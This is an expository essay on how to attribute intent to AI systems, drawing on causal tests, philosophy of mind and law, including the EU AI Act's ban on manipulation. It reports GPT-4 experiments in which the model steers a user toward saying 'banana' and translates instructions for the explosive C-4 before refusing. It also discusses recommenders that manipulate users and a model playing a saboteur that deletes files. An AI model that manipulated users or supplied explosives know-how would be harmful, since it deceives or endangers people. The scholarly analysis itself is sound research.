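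Robust optimality is a very strong assumption because it requires the agent to respond perfectly to every change, including changes unlike anything in its training. A real system may carry on as before because it has not detected that the outcome is guaranteed, so the test would miss its intention. It may also change its behaviour because it handles the new situation badly, which would lead the test to attribute an intention that does not exist. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition could attribute intent to a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent.

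Engineers also have to choose how to run the test. They could retrain the recommender in a simulator where some users always watch, or leave it unchanged and give it information showing that a user will watch. Retraining shows what the training process rewards, but only the second method shows what the finished system responds to, and the results could differ.

### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers placed it in front of an agent trained on these levels, the agent still ran to the end. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the agent's behaviour, so it had not been running to get the coin, even though its designers had rewarded it for doing so. Agents trained with the coin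 in varied places did change course, which suggests that they intended to get the coin.

The system's behaviour clearly did not match its designers' purpose here. But the test was incomplete, because the definition also requires investigators to check combinations of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible in practice. The result shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent to run to the end.

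Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 advised calling for emergency help and not self-treating. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek medical help.

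In another dialogue, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed, but if the user had suggested an apple, it kept hinting. When GPT-4 was then told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to elicit "monkey" first and moved on to "banana" once it had succeeded, which, under the test, is how an agent should treat a means.

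The banana dialogue is better evidence than the ambulance one because the apple works as a control, showing that mentioning a fruit did not by itself make GPT-4 stop hinting. The ambulance sentence has no such control and could have changed the answer in other ways, for example by suggesting that professionals were already involved.

The problem is more obvious in a third case. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so a naive application of the test implies that it had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

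Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. In that case, it did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Or it may have understood all along, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. If so, they say, teaching the user may have been intentional.

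The extra sentence was supposed to hold the user's knowledge constant, but it also gave GPT-4 new information or changed its priorities. Either way, the experiment did not isolate the outcome. A natural control would be to name C-4 without saying that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the statement about the user's knowledge would not explain the change in its response.

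Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* that a model's responses vary from one sample to the next, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a change to the prompt. They therefore keep a response fixed and measure how the change affects the probabilities of each next word or word fragment. They used this method on a Gemma 4 model and a DeepSeek-R1 model to study how a suggestion can influence reasoning that never mentions it. The published GPT-4 dialogues show only one reply to each prompt, so they don't show how much the replies vary.

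If an intervention changes a model's answer, that may show only that the model was undecided. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning at 240 points and inserted a single sentence that recommended its second-choice move, supported its first choice or named no move. The less confident the agent was in its first choice, the more easily a sentence against that choice swayed it (rank correlation −0.42).

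Investigators also need to decide what counts as a change. Ward and colleagues looked for differences in meaning, since two replies can use different words to do the same thing. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a more formal method, which describes the agent's action in abstract terms and estimates how that description would have differed in another situation. These three studies do not test for intent, but anyone repeating the GPT-4 experiments could use their methods.

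### Removing a reason to influence something

AI safety researchers had already studied a closely related idea, instrumental goals, which a system pursues as a means to something else. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define an instrumental control incentive in *Agent Incentives*. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a variable if its decision's effect on that variable, apart from the decision's other effects, changes the agent's utility. The incentive can exist only if the causal diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision to the variable and on to the agent's utility.

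Ward and colleagues prove that the same rule applies to intent. If no such path exists, the agent cannot intentionally cause the outcome. If one does exist, the agent intends the outcome in at least one model with the same arrows, but not necessarily in the actual model. If engineers have the causal structure right, they can therefore use a diagram to rule out an intention before they train anything, but they need the model's numerical values or an experiment to establish one.

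The rule also suggests how to design safer systems. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender that is rewarded for clicks and might choose posts that change users' opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase its reward. This works only if the predictions reflect the original preferences without the effects of earlier posts.

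Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this approach. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, as political beliefs might be. Their method trains the agent on only the effects of its actions that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part. They say the resulting agent does not intend to affect the delicate part, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense.

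Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so. Their method instead calculates the reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then doesn't increase the calculated reward, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, so it will benefit from an accident but won't cause one in order to benefit.

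Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Under ordinary training, the recommender encouraged users to develop more predictable tastes. Their method reduced the change in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Tastes still changed because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random.

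The calculation also requires knowing what would have happened to the delicate part under some default behaviour. Experiments alone generally cannot reveal this over several time steps, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. A company that can simulate its users only roughly could still remove the incentive, but it might misjudge the remaining effects.

### Side effects

The simulated users' tastes changed even when the recommender had no incentive to change them. Ward and colleagues never count such side effects as intended, however certain or harmful they are. But criminal law often treats near-certain side effects as intended, as does Ashton's definition of oblique intent.

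Ashton's 2021 paper on counterfactual accounts applies this to the man who bombs his own aircraft for the insurance. Suppose he values the payout at 100, a shopping trip at 1 and the passengers' deaths at a negative number k. Planting the bomb is worth 100 + k. If the payout were guaranteed, going shopping would be worth 101, so he would have no reason to plant the bomb. The deaths play no part in this reasoning, so he did not intend them under the 2018 definition. The 2015 definition gives the same answer, because he would still plant the bomb if the passengers could not die.

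Ashton therefore adds oblique intent to both accounts, restating his legal definition in terms of probability. If an agent intends some result, it also obliquely intends a different outcome as a side effect if either of these holds:

- P(side effect, given the action) > C
- P(side effect, given the action and the intended result) > C

P is probability, and C is a threshold between 0 and 1 that Ashton does not specify. The second condition covers the unreliable bomb. Neither condition refers to how the agent values the side effect.

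The addition is easy to apply, but it covers trivial consequences as well as serious ones. Ashton notes that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping, since planting the bomb makes that certain. This does no harm if the law applies the definition only to results it already prohibits, such as death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead exclude side effects from intent and define a separate degree of blameworthiness. It depends on how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, and it is lower if the alternative was burdensome. Someone who diverts the trolley can then be fully blameworthy for the death on the side track without having intended it. This reserves the word "intend" for the agent's reasons, but it does not help a court whose rules require intent and count foresight of a nearly certain outcome as intent.

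The right definition depends on the question. A narrow definition suits a rule against cutting prices to drive out a rival, because a shopkeeper who merely foresees that her rival will close has done nothing wrong. It also suits an engineer who wants to predict what a system would do if circumstances changed. For example, Bob would still burn down his garage if Alice had parked elsewhere, but not if he were no longer insured. An offence such as murder needs a broader definition, because the aircraft bomber would escape conviction under one that ignored near-certain deaths.

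The distinction also affects how to fix a harmful system. Suppose a recommender distresses its users because only distressed people keep watching. Training it to ignore any reward that comes through distress removes its incentive to upset them. But if distress is only a by-product of fast, loud videos, none of the recommender's reward comes through distress, so the same training would change nothing. The designers would have to penalise distress directly or restrict what the recommender can show.

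## The view that intent is the best explanation of what a system does

To run a causal test, investigators need a model of the system's choices or a way to rerun them under changed conditions. People routinely attribute intentions without either. A chess player who sees her opponent's knight move towards her queen concludes that he means to attack it, and plans her reply. Dennett thought that we can also learn what intentions are from this everyday practice. He held that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as having them. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism.

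### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett distinguished three "stances", or strategies for predicting what something will do. *Cognitive automata and the law* (Sartor, 2009) applies them to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov.

We take the physical stance when we predict a thing's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. This works for a phone dropped from a tower, but for the chess computer Deep Blue we would need to know the electrical condition of every component. We take the design stance when we assume that a machine will do what its designers built it to do. We can then expect Deep Blue to play well, but we cannot predict its next move. Even a programmer who helped write the software could not work it out by running the instructions in his head.

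The intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent. We work out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want given its purpose, and then expect it to do whatever best serves those wants. A player who leaves a rook undefended can expect Deep Blue to take it, because the machine has the goal of winning and information about where the rook is. The other stances are still useful when this one fails, as when the screen goes blank mid-game because of a loose connection.

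*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* makes a similar case for language models. We can predict much more about how a model will treat a customer who asks for a refund by assuming that it wants to help the customer within the company's rules than by knowing that engineers trained it to predict the next word.

Dennett argued that the intentional stance is more than a shortcut for people who know too little. He imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They could predict how a stockbroker will place an order for shares, but they would miss that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. Similarly, a recommender might show one user a horror trailer and another a report about burglaries. The calculations differ, but the goal of holding attention explains both choices and helps predict what a third user will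 see.

### Explanation as evidence of agency

Dennett wrote that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. This can make agency seem to depend on the observer. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) therefore treats explanatory success as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. We believe in gravity because it explains how bodies move. Similarly, if treating an AI system as an agent explains it well, and especially if we cannot explain it otherwise, we have evidence that it really is one. List compares explanatory success to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

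In List's version, further evidence can outweigh the evidence that first led us to attribute intent. If engineers found that an apparently purposeful chatbot was following a fixed script, he could conclude that it had never been an agent. But he denies that finding an algorithm is enough to show that a system is not an agent. People can also be described at a lower level, in terms of neurons and chemical signals, but we can still explain their votes by their political goals.

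Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who have written about what ChatGPT wants, call their version of this view "objective interpretationism". In a comment on the pauldfr Substack, Goldstein compares beliefs and desires to tectonic plates. On his view, whether plates exist depends only on whether our best geological theory includes them. He takes the data of psychology to be behaviour, so a chatbot has desires if and only if desires are part of the best theory of its behaviour. Goldstein thinks we have no more reason to say that a chatbot merely acts as if it had desires than to say that the Earth merely acts as if it had plates.

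On this view, deciding what a chatbot wants means comparing hypotheses. Suppose a chatbot often praises its users' work. It may want to help them or only to please them. If a user describes a business plan with a serious flaw, the first hypothesis predicts that the chatbot will point out the flaw, and the second predicts more praise. The better hypothesis is the one that correctly predicts more new cases.

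Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the harder case of language models. A model could be seen as something like a photocopier, whose output has meaning only because people wrote the original text. But a model can also make up a name for something new and keep using it. If the best explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to that thing, an interpretationist can count this as evidence that the model has intentions.

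The comparison with geology is open to dispute. The blog's author replied to Goldstein that we infer that tectonic plates exist because they cause the things we observe, whereas objective interpretationism requires no structured representation inside the chatbot. Sartor illustrates the issue with two programs that play draughts identically. One evaluates possible moves and the opponent's replies, while the other looks up each position in an enormous table. Both programs intend to win if behaviour is all that matters, but perhaps only the first does if intentions are internal states.

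The table is unrealistic, since draughts has roughly 500 billion billion possible positions and someone would have to work out a move for each. But the example shows how interpretationists differ from those who regard intent as a fact about how a system decides. Ward and colleagues partly agree with each side, because their behavioural test would treat the two programs alike if they responded identically to every change.

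### Contracts made by software

Sartor is mainly interested in a practical problem. Software already negotiates and concludes contracts that no person has reviewed, but contract law refers to intentions, mistakes and deceit. Sartor would apply these existing terms to software whenever the intentional stance is the best way to understand it. He rejects both removing the terms from the law for everyone and writing a second set of rules for machines.

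Sartor imagines a program that sells old jewellery online. An expert has entered a gold ring in its database as gold-coated silver, so the program offers the ring for 20 euros. A buyer accepts, although the photograph clearly shows "solid gold 18 K". A human seller who made this mistake could usually cancel the sale, because the mistake was important and the buyer should have noticed it. If software cannot have beliefs, it cannot make mistakes, and the exchange of messages would seem to create a valid contract. He concludes that we should attribute the false belief to the program and allow the owner to cancel.

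This example is less convincing than it looks, because the expert made the mistake first and a court could rely on that. Sartor's second example avoids this problem. A program sends the message "price offered Euro 75" to another computer system, which crashes because of a fault in that system. In one version the program is making a real offer, and in the other it knows about the fault and sends the message to cause the crash.

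The law often limits liability to the normal effects of an act, and a crash is not a normal effect of a price offer. If the program's intention made no difference, its owner would pay nothing whether or not the program meant to cause the crash, and people could profit from software that exploits other systems' faults. Sartor therefore holds that the owner should pay if the program caused the crash deliberately. A pattern of offers might show this, though a single offer could not. If the program sends such offers only to systems with the fault and never follows up when they accept, an intention to crash them explains its behaviour better than an intention to buy.

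None of this makes the program a legal person. Sartor distinguishes between holding rights and duties, creating them for oneself, and creating them for someone else. Contracting software needs only the ability to do the last. Its contracts bind the owner because he chose to delegate the decisions to it, even though he did not foresee or want each particular contract.

Sartor also sees practical problems with making such programs legal persons. A program has no fixed location and can split into indistinguishable copies, and its owner could empty its account and leave its creditors unpaid. He suggests that anyone who wants to limit their liability should set up a company and let the software act for it.

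### Thermostats, storms and chess computers

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. We can predict this by saying it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems, and the thermostat seems a clear case.

Dennett partly accepted this consequence. He allowed that a thermostat has a few crude beliefs and differs from us in degree. But he excluded a lectern, because attributing beliefs and desires to it lets us predict nothing we did not already know. We could say, for example, that it stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there.

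List sets a higher standard. He would treat a system as a choice-making agent only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. A thermostat doesn't meet this standard because a mechanical explanation is just as good and arguably simpler. He says the same of a chess computer, which we can describe as following a rule that assigns one move to each position.

So List and Sartor disagree about a standard example even though both judge systems by how well the intentional stance explains them. List himself notes a reason to doubt his answer. If we can state the rule only as picking the move that scores highest on the computer's objective, the explanation may still rely on goals and choices. His answer is plausible for a program that plays noughts and crosses, because its complete rule would fit on a few pages. But for Deep Blue the rule exists only in principle, and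 no opponent could use it.

List adds that if an AI system is so complex that other explanations are infeasible in practice, we have the same grounds for treating it as an agent as we have with people. Complexity cannot be enough, since weather is complex and attributing goals to a storm does not help us predict it. Sartor fills this gap by arguing that the stance is useful to the extent that a system can select, from a wide range of options, the behaviour that suits its objective. A storm cannot do this, and a thermostat can only switch the heating on or off.

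People who locate intent inside the machine also need to say how much complexity they require. Sartor suggests that an internal state is a goal if it makes the system tend towards a result and ends once the system has achieved it, but the closed switch in a thermostat meets this definition.

If the recommender always shows the video with the longest predicted viewing time, that simple rule already explains why it shows frightening videos. On this view, attributing an intention to distress people would be justified only if that intention predicted something the rule does not.

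### Characters that a language model plays

A language model's behavior is hard to explain by intent because the model seems to have too many aims. The same model can play a patient tutor in one conversation and a scheming villain in the next. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued in 2023 that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. Training on a vast amount of human writing lets the model continue a conversation as many different characters, and the prompt narrows down which one. If the chatbot writes that it wants to survive, this may only be what such a character would say.

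They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who has thought of an object has to stick to it. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object and answer each question consistently without ever having chosen one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

Goldstein replies that people who find this troubling are looking for a single set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. He and Lederman treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The tutor and the villain can therefore differ without contradiction, as two people can. On this view, one agent in the dialogue that Ward and colleagues designed intended to get its user to say "banana", although GPT-4 has no such intention in general.

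This answer fits the behaviour well, but it doesn't explain patterns across conversations. If a company's chatbot misleads customers in a thousand conversations, there are a thousand short-lived agents with similar intentions, and none of them aims to produce the overall pattern. To explain that pattern, we have to look at the training or the company's instructions.

*Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) defends another interpretation, on which the model generates fictional characters. On this view, psychological terms help us predict what these characters will do, much as they do with characters in novels, but the model does not have the characters' mental states. The paper's main objection to the opposing view is that nobody has explained how training would produce such states.

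The analogy with novels fails when the character can act. A poisoner in a novel harms nobody, but a language model playing a saboteur can delete a company's files if it has access to them. Shanahan and his colleagues made a similar point about a chatbot that tricks a user into sending real money. If the model deletes files, we still need to explain why it deleted those and not others, and the saboteur's aims may be the best available explanation.

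Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct. Chalmers also offers the term "quasi-belief" for people who are unsure whether interpretationism is correct. A system has a quasi-belief if it passes the interpretationist's test, whether or not it has a real belief. An engineer who wants to predict a chatbot's behavior could do so just as well by talking of quasi-intentions, but a court would have to decide whether a quasi-intention is what the statute means by intention.

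Some language models are too inconsistent for any of these descriptions to work well, since slightly rewording a question can change their answers. List accepts that this is evidence against stable beliefs, but he agrees with Levinstein and Herrmann that the question is largely empirical. Training that rewards only good predictions may still produce internal states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein looked for both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They found some support in how models play games, but did not consider the evidence decisive.

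Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that greater consistency might only make a mistaken impression more convincing. They cite ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding because of superficial cues. This is a good reason to distrust impressions, but interpretationists can reply that they test an attribution by whether it predicts new behaviour. ELIZA fails this test because it followed a short list of rules for rephrasing what users typed, and those rules predict its replies better than the assumption that it cared about the user.

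### Intentions as commitments

Bratman's planning theory treats intentions as commitments, so attributing one to a system takes more than successfully predicting its behavior. An agent that intends to do something rules out conflicting options, has to work out how to do it, and keeps adjusting its efforts until it succeeds or has reason to reconsider.

Bratman illustrated this with two bomber pilots. One intends to kill the children in a school in order to demoralise the enemy. The other intends to destroy a weapons factory next door and knows the explosion will kill the same children. Suppose each then considers a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school. The first pilot has to reject it because it would defeat his plan, but the second has no such reason to reject it. Both expect the children to die, but only the first pilot's further planning depends on their deaths.

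In 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's idea into a formal definition. An agent has a persistent goal if three conditions hold:

- It believes that the result is not yet true.
- It wants the result to become true later.
- It will keep this goal at least until it believes that the result has come about or never will.

Cohen and Levesque define intending an action as having a persistent goal of doing it knowingly and not by accident. This definition would make an agent too stubborn, so they added a version in which the agent can also drop the goal when its reason for the goal disappears. Under that version, someone who intends to buy music for a party can change her mind if the host cancels.

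Some software meets this standard by design. *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2019) describes the belief-desire-intention architecture, which is based on Bratman's theory. Such a program has one store for information about the world, another for its goals, and a library of plans. Each plan specifies a set of actions, when the program should consider the plan, and when the program may abandon it. The program's intentions are the plans it has selected.

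Lagioia and Sartor give the example of a bot that has 15 minutes to find the cheapest copy of a music track. When the time is up, the bot forms the belief that a certain seller has the best price and selects the plan of buying from that seller. An engineer could find both in the program's stored data. The plan counts as an intention because it controls what the bot does next. The label alone would not be enough, since a programmer can call any list "intentions".

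The Random Darknet Shopper was a bot that artists programmed to make one random purchase a week from an online black market, with a budget of $100 in Bitcoin. Its purchases included fake designer jeans, a set of fire-brigade master keys and ten ecstasy pills. Swiss prosecutors seized the pills and the bot but later dropped the case. Lagioia and Sartor use the bot to discuss who would be liable for such purchases. On either Dennett's or Bratman's account, it is hard to see how the bot could have intended to buy drugs. Attributing a desire for ecstasy to it would not have helped anyone predict a random choice, and no plan to obtain ecstasy guided its search.

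Lagioia and Sartor think that the difference between intended and unintended harm matters for prevention. They imagine a medical robot that gives a patient a fatal drug because it doesn't know about the patient's allergy, and another that knows about the allergy and gives the drug to kill the patient, perhaps to save the cost of treatment. To prevent such deaths, engineers have to improve what the first robot knows or restrict what it does, but they need only stop the second from adopting such a plan.

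Lagioia and Sartor suggest that investigators who cannot inspect a program's plans should presume that it intended results it could foresee as highly likely. This abandons Bratman's standard, because a program can foresee a result that plays no part in its plans, and it would treat both bomber pilots alike.

Bratman's standard is also stricter than the law usually requires. Someone who hits a stranger in a sudden rage intends the blow without having planned it. Commitment matters more when an offence requires an intention about the future, as theft does. A recommender that picks each video afresh may have no such commitment and still show a particular video to hold someone's attention.

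Language-model agents, which use a model to carry out tasks over many steps, are harder to classify. *Agents and Philosophy* describes much of their design, including lasting memory, goal tracking and multi-step planning, as a reinvention of belief-desire-intention ideas. But in the older belief-desire-intention architecture, the selected plan controls the program until a condition for reconsidering it arises, whereas a language model reads its written plan along with the rest of its input and may depart from it at any step.

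Whether such an agent has a commitment therefore depends on how it behaves after making a plan. Engineers could block the first route to its goal and see whether it looks for another, or offer it a tempting option that conflicts with the plan and see whether it keeps to the plan. An agent that completes a long programming task must pass tests like these much of the time, or its later steps would undo its earlier ones. But success on one task does not show that it will keep to its plans on others.

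The same model can also have a commitment in one setting but not in another. A chatbot that plays twenty questions without choosing an object has no object to commit to. If it first writes "toaster" in private notes and consults them before each answer, it may have a real commitment for the rest of the game. To check, an engineer could change the word to "umbrella" before the first question and see whether the answers change.

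## The view that machines have no intent and the law should not look for it

Ayres and Balkin, law professors at Yale, think that courts should not have to look for intent inside a machine. They argue that present AI systems lack intentions in the human sense, so liability for using them should not depend on intent.

A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone might believe that a recommender intends to distress its users but want the law to ignore that intent because it is too expensive to prove. Someone else might deny that machines intend anything but want courts to treat them as if they did.

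### Words that refer without a speaker who means them

Ayres and Balkin mostly assert that machines lack intentions, but philosophers have argued for this view in the case of language models, and Freire and colleagues review several of their arguments. Someone who tells a driver that a bridge is closed normally wants the driver to believe it and take another road. Montemayor argues that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had no such communicative intentions, because it had no goals or motives for communicating and could not take part in activities with a shared purpose.

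The fact that a chatbot's sentences are about things does not settle whether it has intent. If it writes that the bridge is closed, the sentence is true or false whoever produced it. Grindrod accepts that a model's words can refer, using Ruth Millikan's theory that words refer when they serve their function through a mapping between language and the world. Freire and colleagues point out that this theory leaves open whether the model uses the mapping intentionally. A roadside sign that lights up with "ICE" when a sensor gets cold refers to ice without intending to warn anyone.

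Bender and Koller make a related argument with an imaginary octopus. It listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict their replies and eventually impersonates one of them. The imitation fails when a good reply depends on circumstances the octopus cannot observe. They conclude that a system exposed only to words cannot learn their meaning, which they define as a relation between words and communicative intentions.

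Attah disagrees, and thinks language models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense, because they select from a system of possible choices. Freire and colleagues doubt that a wide range of possible outputs is enough for intention. They also describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation affected its moves. This makes it harder to dismiss such models as merely manipulating symbols, but Freire and colleagues still find no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentions.

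These arguments are better at showing that a chatbot does not mean what it writes than at showing that it has no aims. The octopus may not understand the messages it sends, but it could still be trying to keep the other person talking. A recommender that only ranks videos writes nothing, but we can still ask whether it aims to cause distress. Ayres and Balkin also limit their claim to the AI programs of 2024, so it may not hold for later systems. Their legal argument might still hold, because much of it concerns the people behind the system.

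### From missing intent to reasonable care

The argument begins with the concern that people could escape liability by replacing human workers with software. Suppose the law lets a politician sue a publisher only if someone there knew that a story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If the publisher replaces its writers and editors with a program that cannot know anything, perhaps nobody has the required state of mind. The politician would then have no claim for the same harm, and other publishers would have a reason to automate. Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one.

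In their view, that duty always falls on human beings and the organisations they run, because technology is a relationship between groups of people. Someone who uses a program to act on their behalf should answer for it, much as an employer answers for an employee. A company that designs or trains a program carelessly resembles the maker of a defective product. A company that hosts a program for others should make it reasonably safe if a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm.

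The law already has two ways of dealing with people whose thoughts are hard to know and with companies that have no single mind. One is to treat them as if they had a certain intention. US tort law, for example, treats a person who acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain as if they had wanted it. The other is to apply an objective standard, as negligence law does when it compares a driver's conduct with that of a reasonable driver, whatever the actual driver was thinking.

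Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would require the people who design, maintain and deploy the program to take reasonable care. They would keep any stricter standard the law already sets, so a firm that uses AI to manage clients' money would owe them the same very high standard of care as a human adviser.

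The presumption resembles the abandoned rule in *DPP v Smith*, but blurring the line between murder and manslaughter matters less here because nobody is trying to grade the program's guilt. A more serious problem is that the presumption and a standard of reasonable care can lead to different outcomes. It is well known that chatbots sometimes invent facts. If courts presumed that a chatbot intended this foreseeable result, even a careful developer could be liable, though it would escape liability under a standard of reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin choose reasonable care in both of the examples they work through.

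Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin's essay as an example of "metaphysical denial". They think people who take this position underestimate how far legal intent already departs from anyone's state of mind. The criticism is only partly fair, because Ayres and Balkin rely on that departure when they propose to ascribe intentions to programs.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should keep looking for intent in people because this protects liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that the defendant understood he was putting others in fear. Without that requirement, people might avoid lawful speech for fear that a court would misjudge it. Programs have no liberty to protect, and the fear of a lawsuit does not silence them.

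But a developer that was liable for careless errors could have its chatbot refuse every question about politicians and crime, and users would then lose true information as well as false. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not protect a malicious speaker merely because listeners might want to hear the speech. That is right about deliberate lies, but it does not show that chatbots would still give useful answers if developers were liable for careless ones. That depends largely on how much care the courts would demand.

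### Defamation and copyright

Under US law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a person's crimes, and it produces invented offences with dates. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot acted with malice. They cite a 2023 complaint in which Mark Walters alleged that ChatGPT had wrongly summarised a lawsuit as accusing him of fraud and embezzlement.

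Private individuals suing for defamation usually need to prove only negligence. To judge negligence, Ayres and Balkin prefer that courts compare a language model to a defectively designed product rather than ask what a careful journalist would have done, because journalists investigate before they publish, while a model predicts text in response to a request. The model's designers should choose training material carefully, test the model, filter out harmful output and keep updating it as new problems appear. They should also warn users when the risk of defamation is high, although a warning would not excuse careless design. If different companies train the basic model, adapt it and offer it to the public, each one's duty would depend on its role.

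The users of a chatbot do have intentions, so the ordinary rules apply to them if they publish what it writes. According to Ayres and Balkin, someone who designs a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, acts with actual malice. Other users should take reasonable steps to check the output before they spread it.

This approach would treat identical sentences differently depending on whether a chatbot or a person wrote them. A senator suing for defamation could win against a chatbot's developer by proving careless design, but could win against a newspaper columnist only by proving that the columnist knew the sentence was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The argument from liberty supports this difference, since the columnist might censor herself and the chatbot would not. The argument is weaker if the developer responds by making the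 chatbot avoid the subject.

Copyright infringement does not require intent, but intent affects what the infringer pays. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and people who deliberately encourage others to infringe are also liable. Ayres and Balkin hold that a language model cannot do anything wilfully, so they again look at whether the people behind it acted reasonably. Developers could buy licences, but training data include works by very many small creators and works whose owners are hard to find.

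Developers can also argue that their copying is "fair use", which US law permits without a licence. Courts normally decide this by comparing one new work with one original, which does not suit a program that can produce endless new works. Ayres and Balkin would instead make the defence depend on what the company did to reduce copying. It might have to block outputs that closely resemble its training material, filter prompts that contain unlicensed works and remove content when copyright owners ask. If it had done enough, its practices would count as fair use even if some copying still occurred.

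They compare this to a US Senate bill from December 2023 on AI in finance. The bill would have removed the mental element from violations of securities law and made people strictly liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. A firm whose trading program misled the market could have defended itself by proving that it had taken such steps, but not by saying that nobody intended to mislead.

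### The European ban on manipulative AI

EU lawmakers reduced the role of intent when they wrote the AI Act's ban on manipulation. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 and the adopted Article 5(1)(a) differ in three main respects:

| | 2021 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" |
| Distortion of behaviour | The system uses the technique "in order to" distort behaviour | Distortion is "the objective, or the effect" |
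| Harm | Physical or psychological harm, actual or likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The draft did not make clear whose purpose mattered. Ashton applied the draft to the recommender's own purpose. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, discussed the intentions of the companies that sell such systems. They predicted that the ban would have little practical effect, partly because few vendors would admit intending to distort anyone's behaviour. A vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave customers to set it up for manipulation, much as some companies market software used to spy on partners as a tool for keeping track of children.

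The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a web page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later the European Commission published its interpretation, *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. Under the guidelines, a company's intent to distort behaviour is enough to meet this part of the ban but is not necessary. For example, a chatbot designed to promote healthy living might exploit some users' vulnerabilities and push them to exercise without rest or water. If this is reasonably likely to cause heart attacks and the provider has not taken suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the provider meant no harm.

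But the adopted text still contains the word "purposefully". The European Commission interprets this as covering techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choices or that "objectively aim" to do so. No human needs to have had that aim, and the Commission accepts that the system itself may pursue it. A system may learn to manipulate people from examples in its training data, or because manipulation earns it better ratings. However, a technique does not count as purposefully manipulative if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

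So a regulator who followed the guidelines might still have to find out whether a recommender's manipulation was incidental, and Ward and colleagues designed their test to answer a similar question. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) makes clear that the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what Article 5 means.

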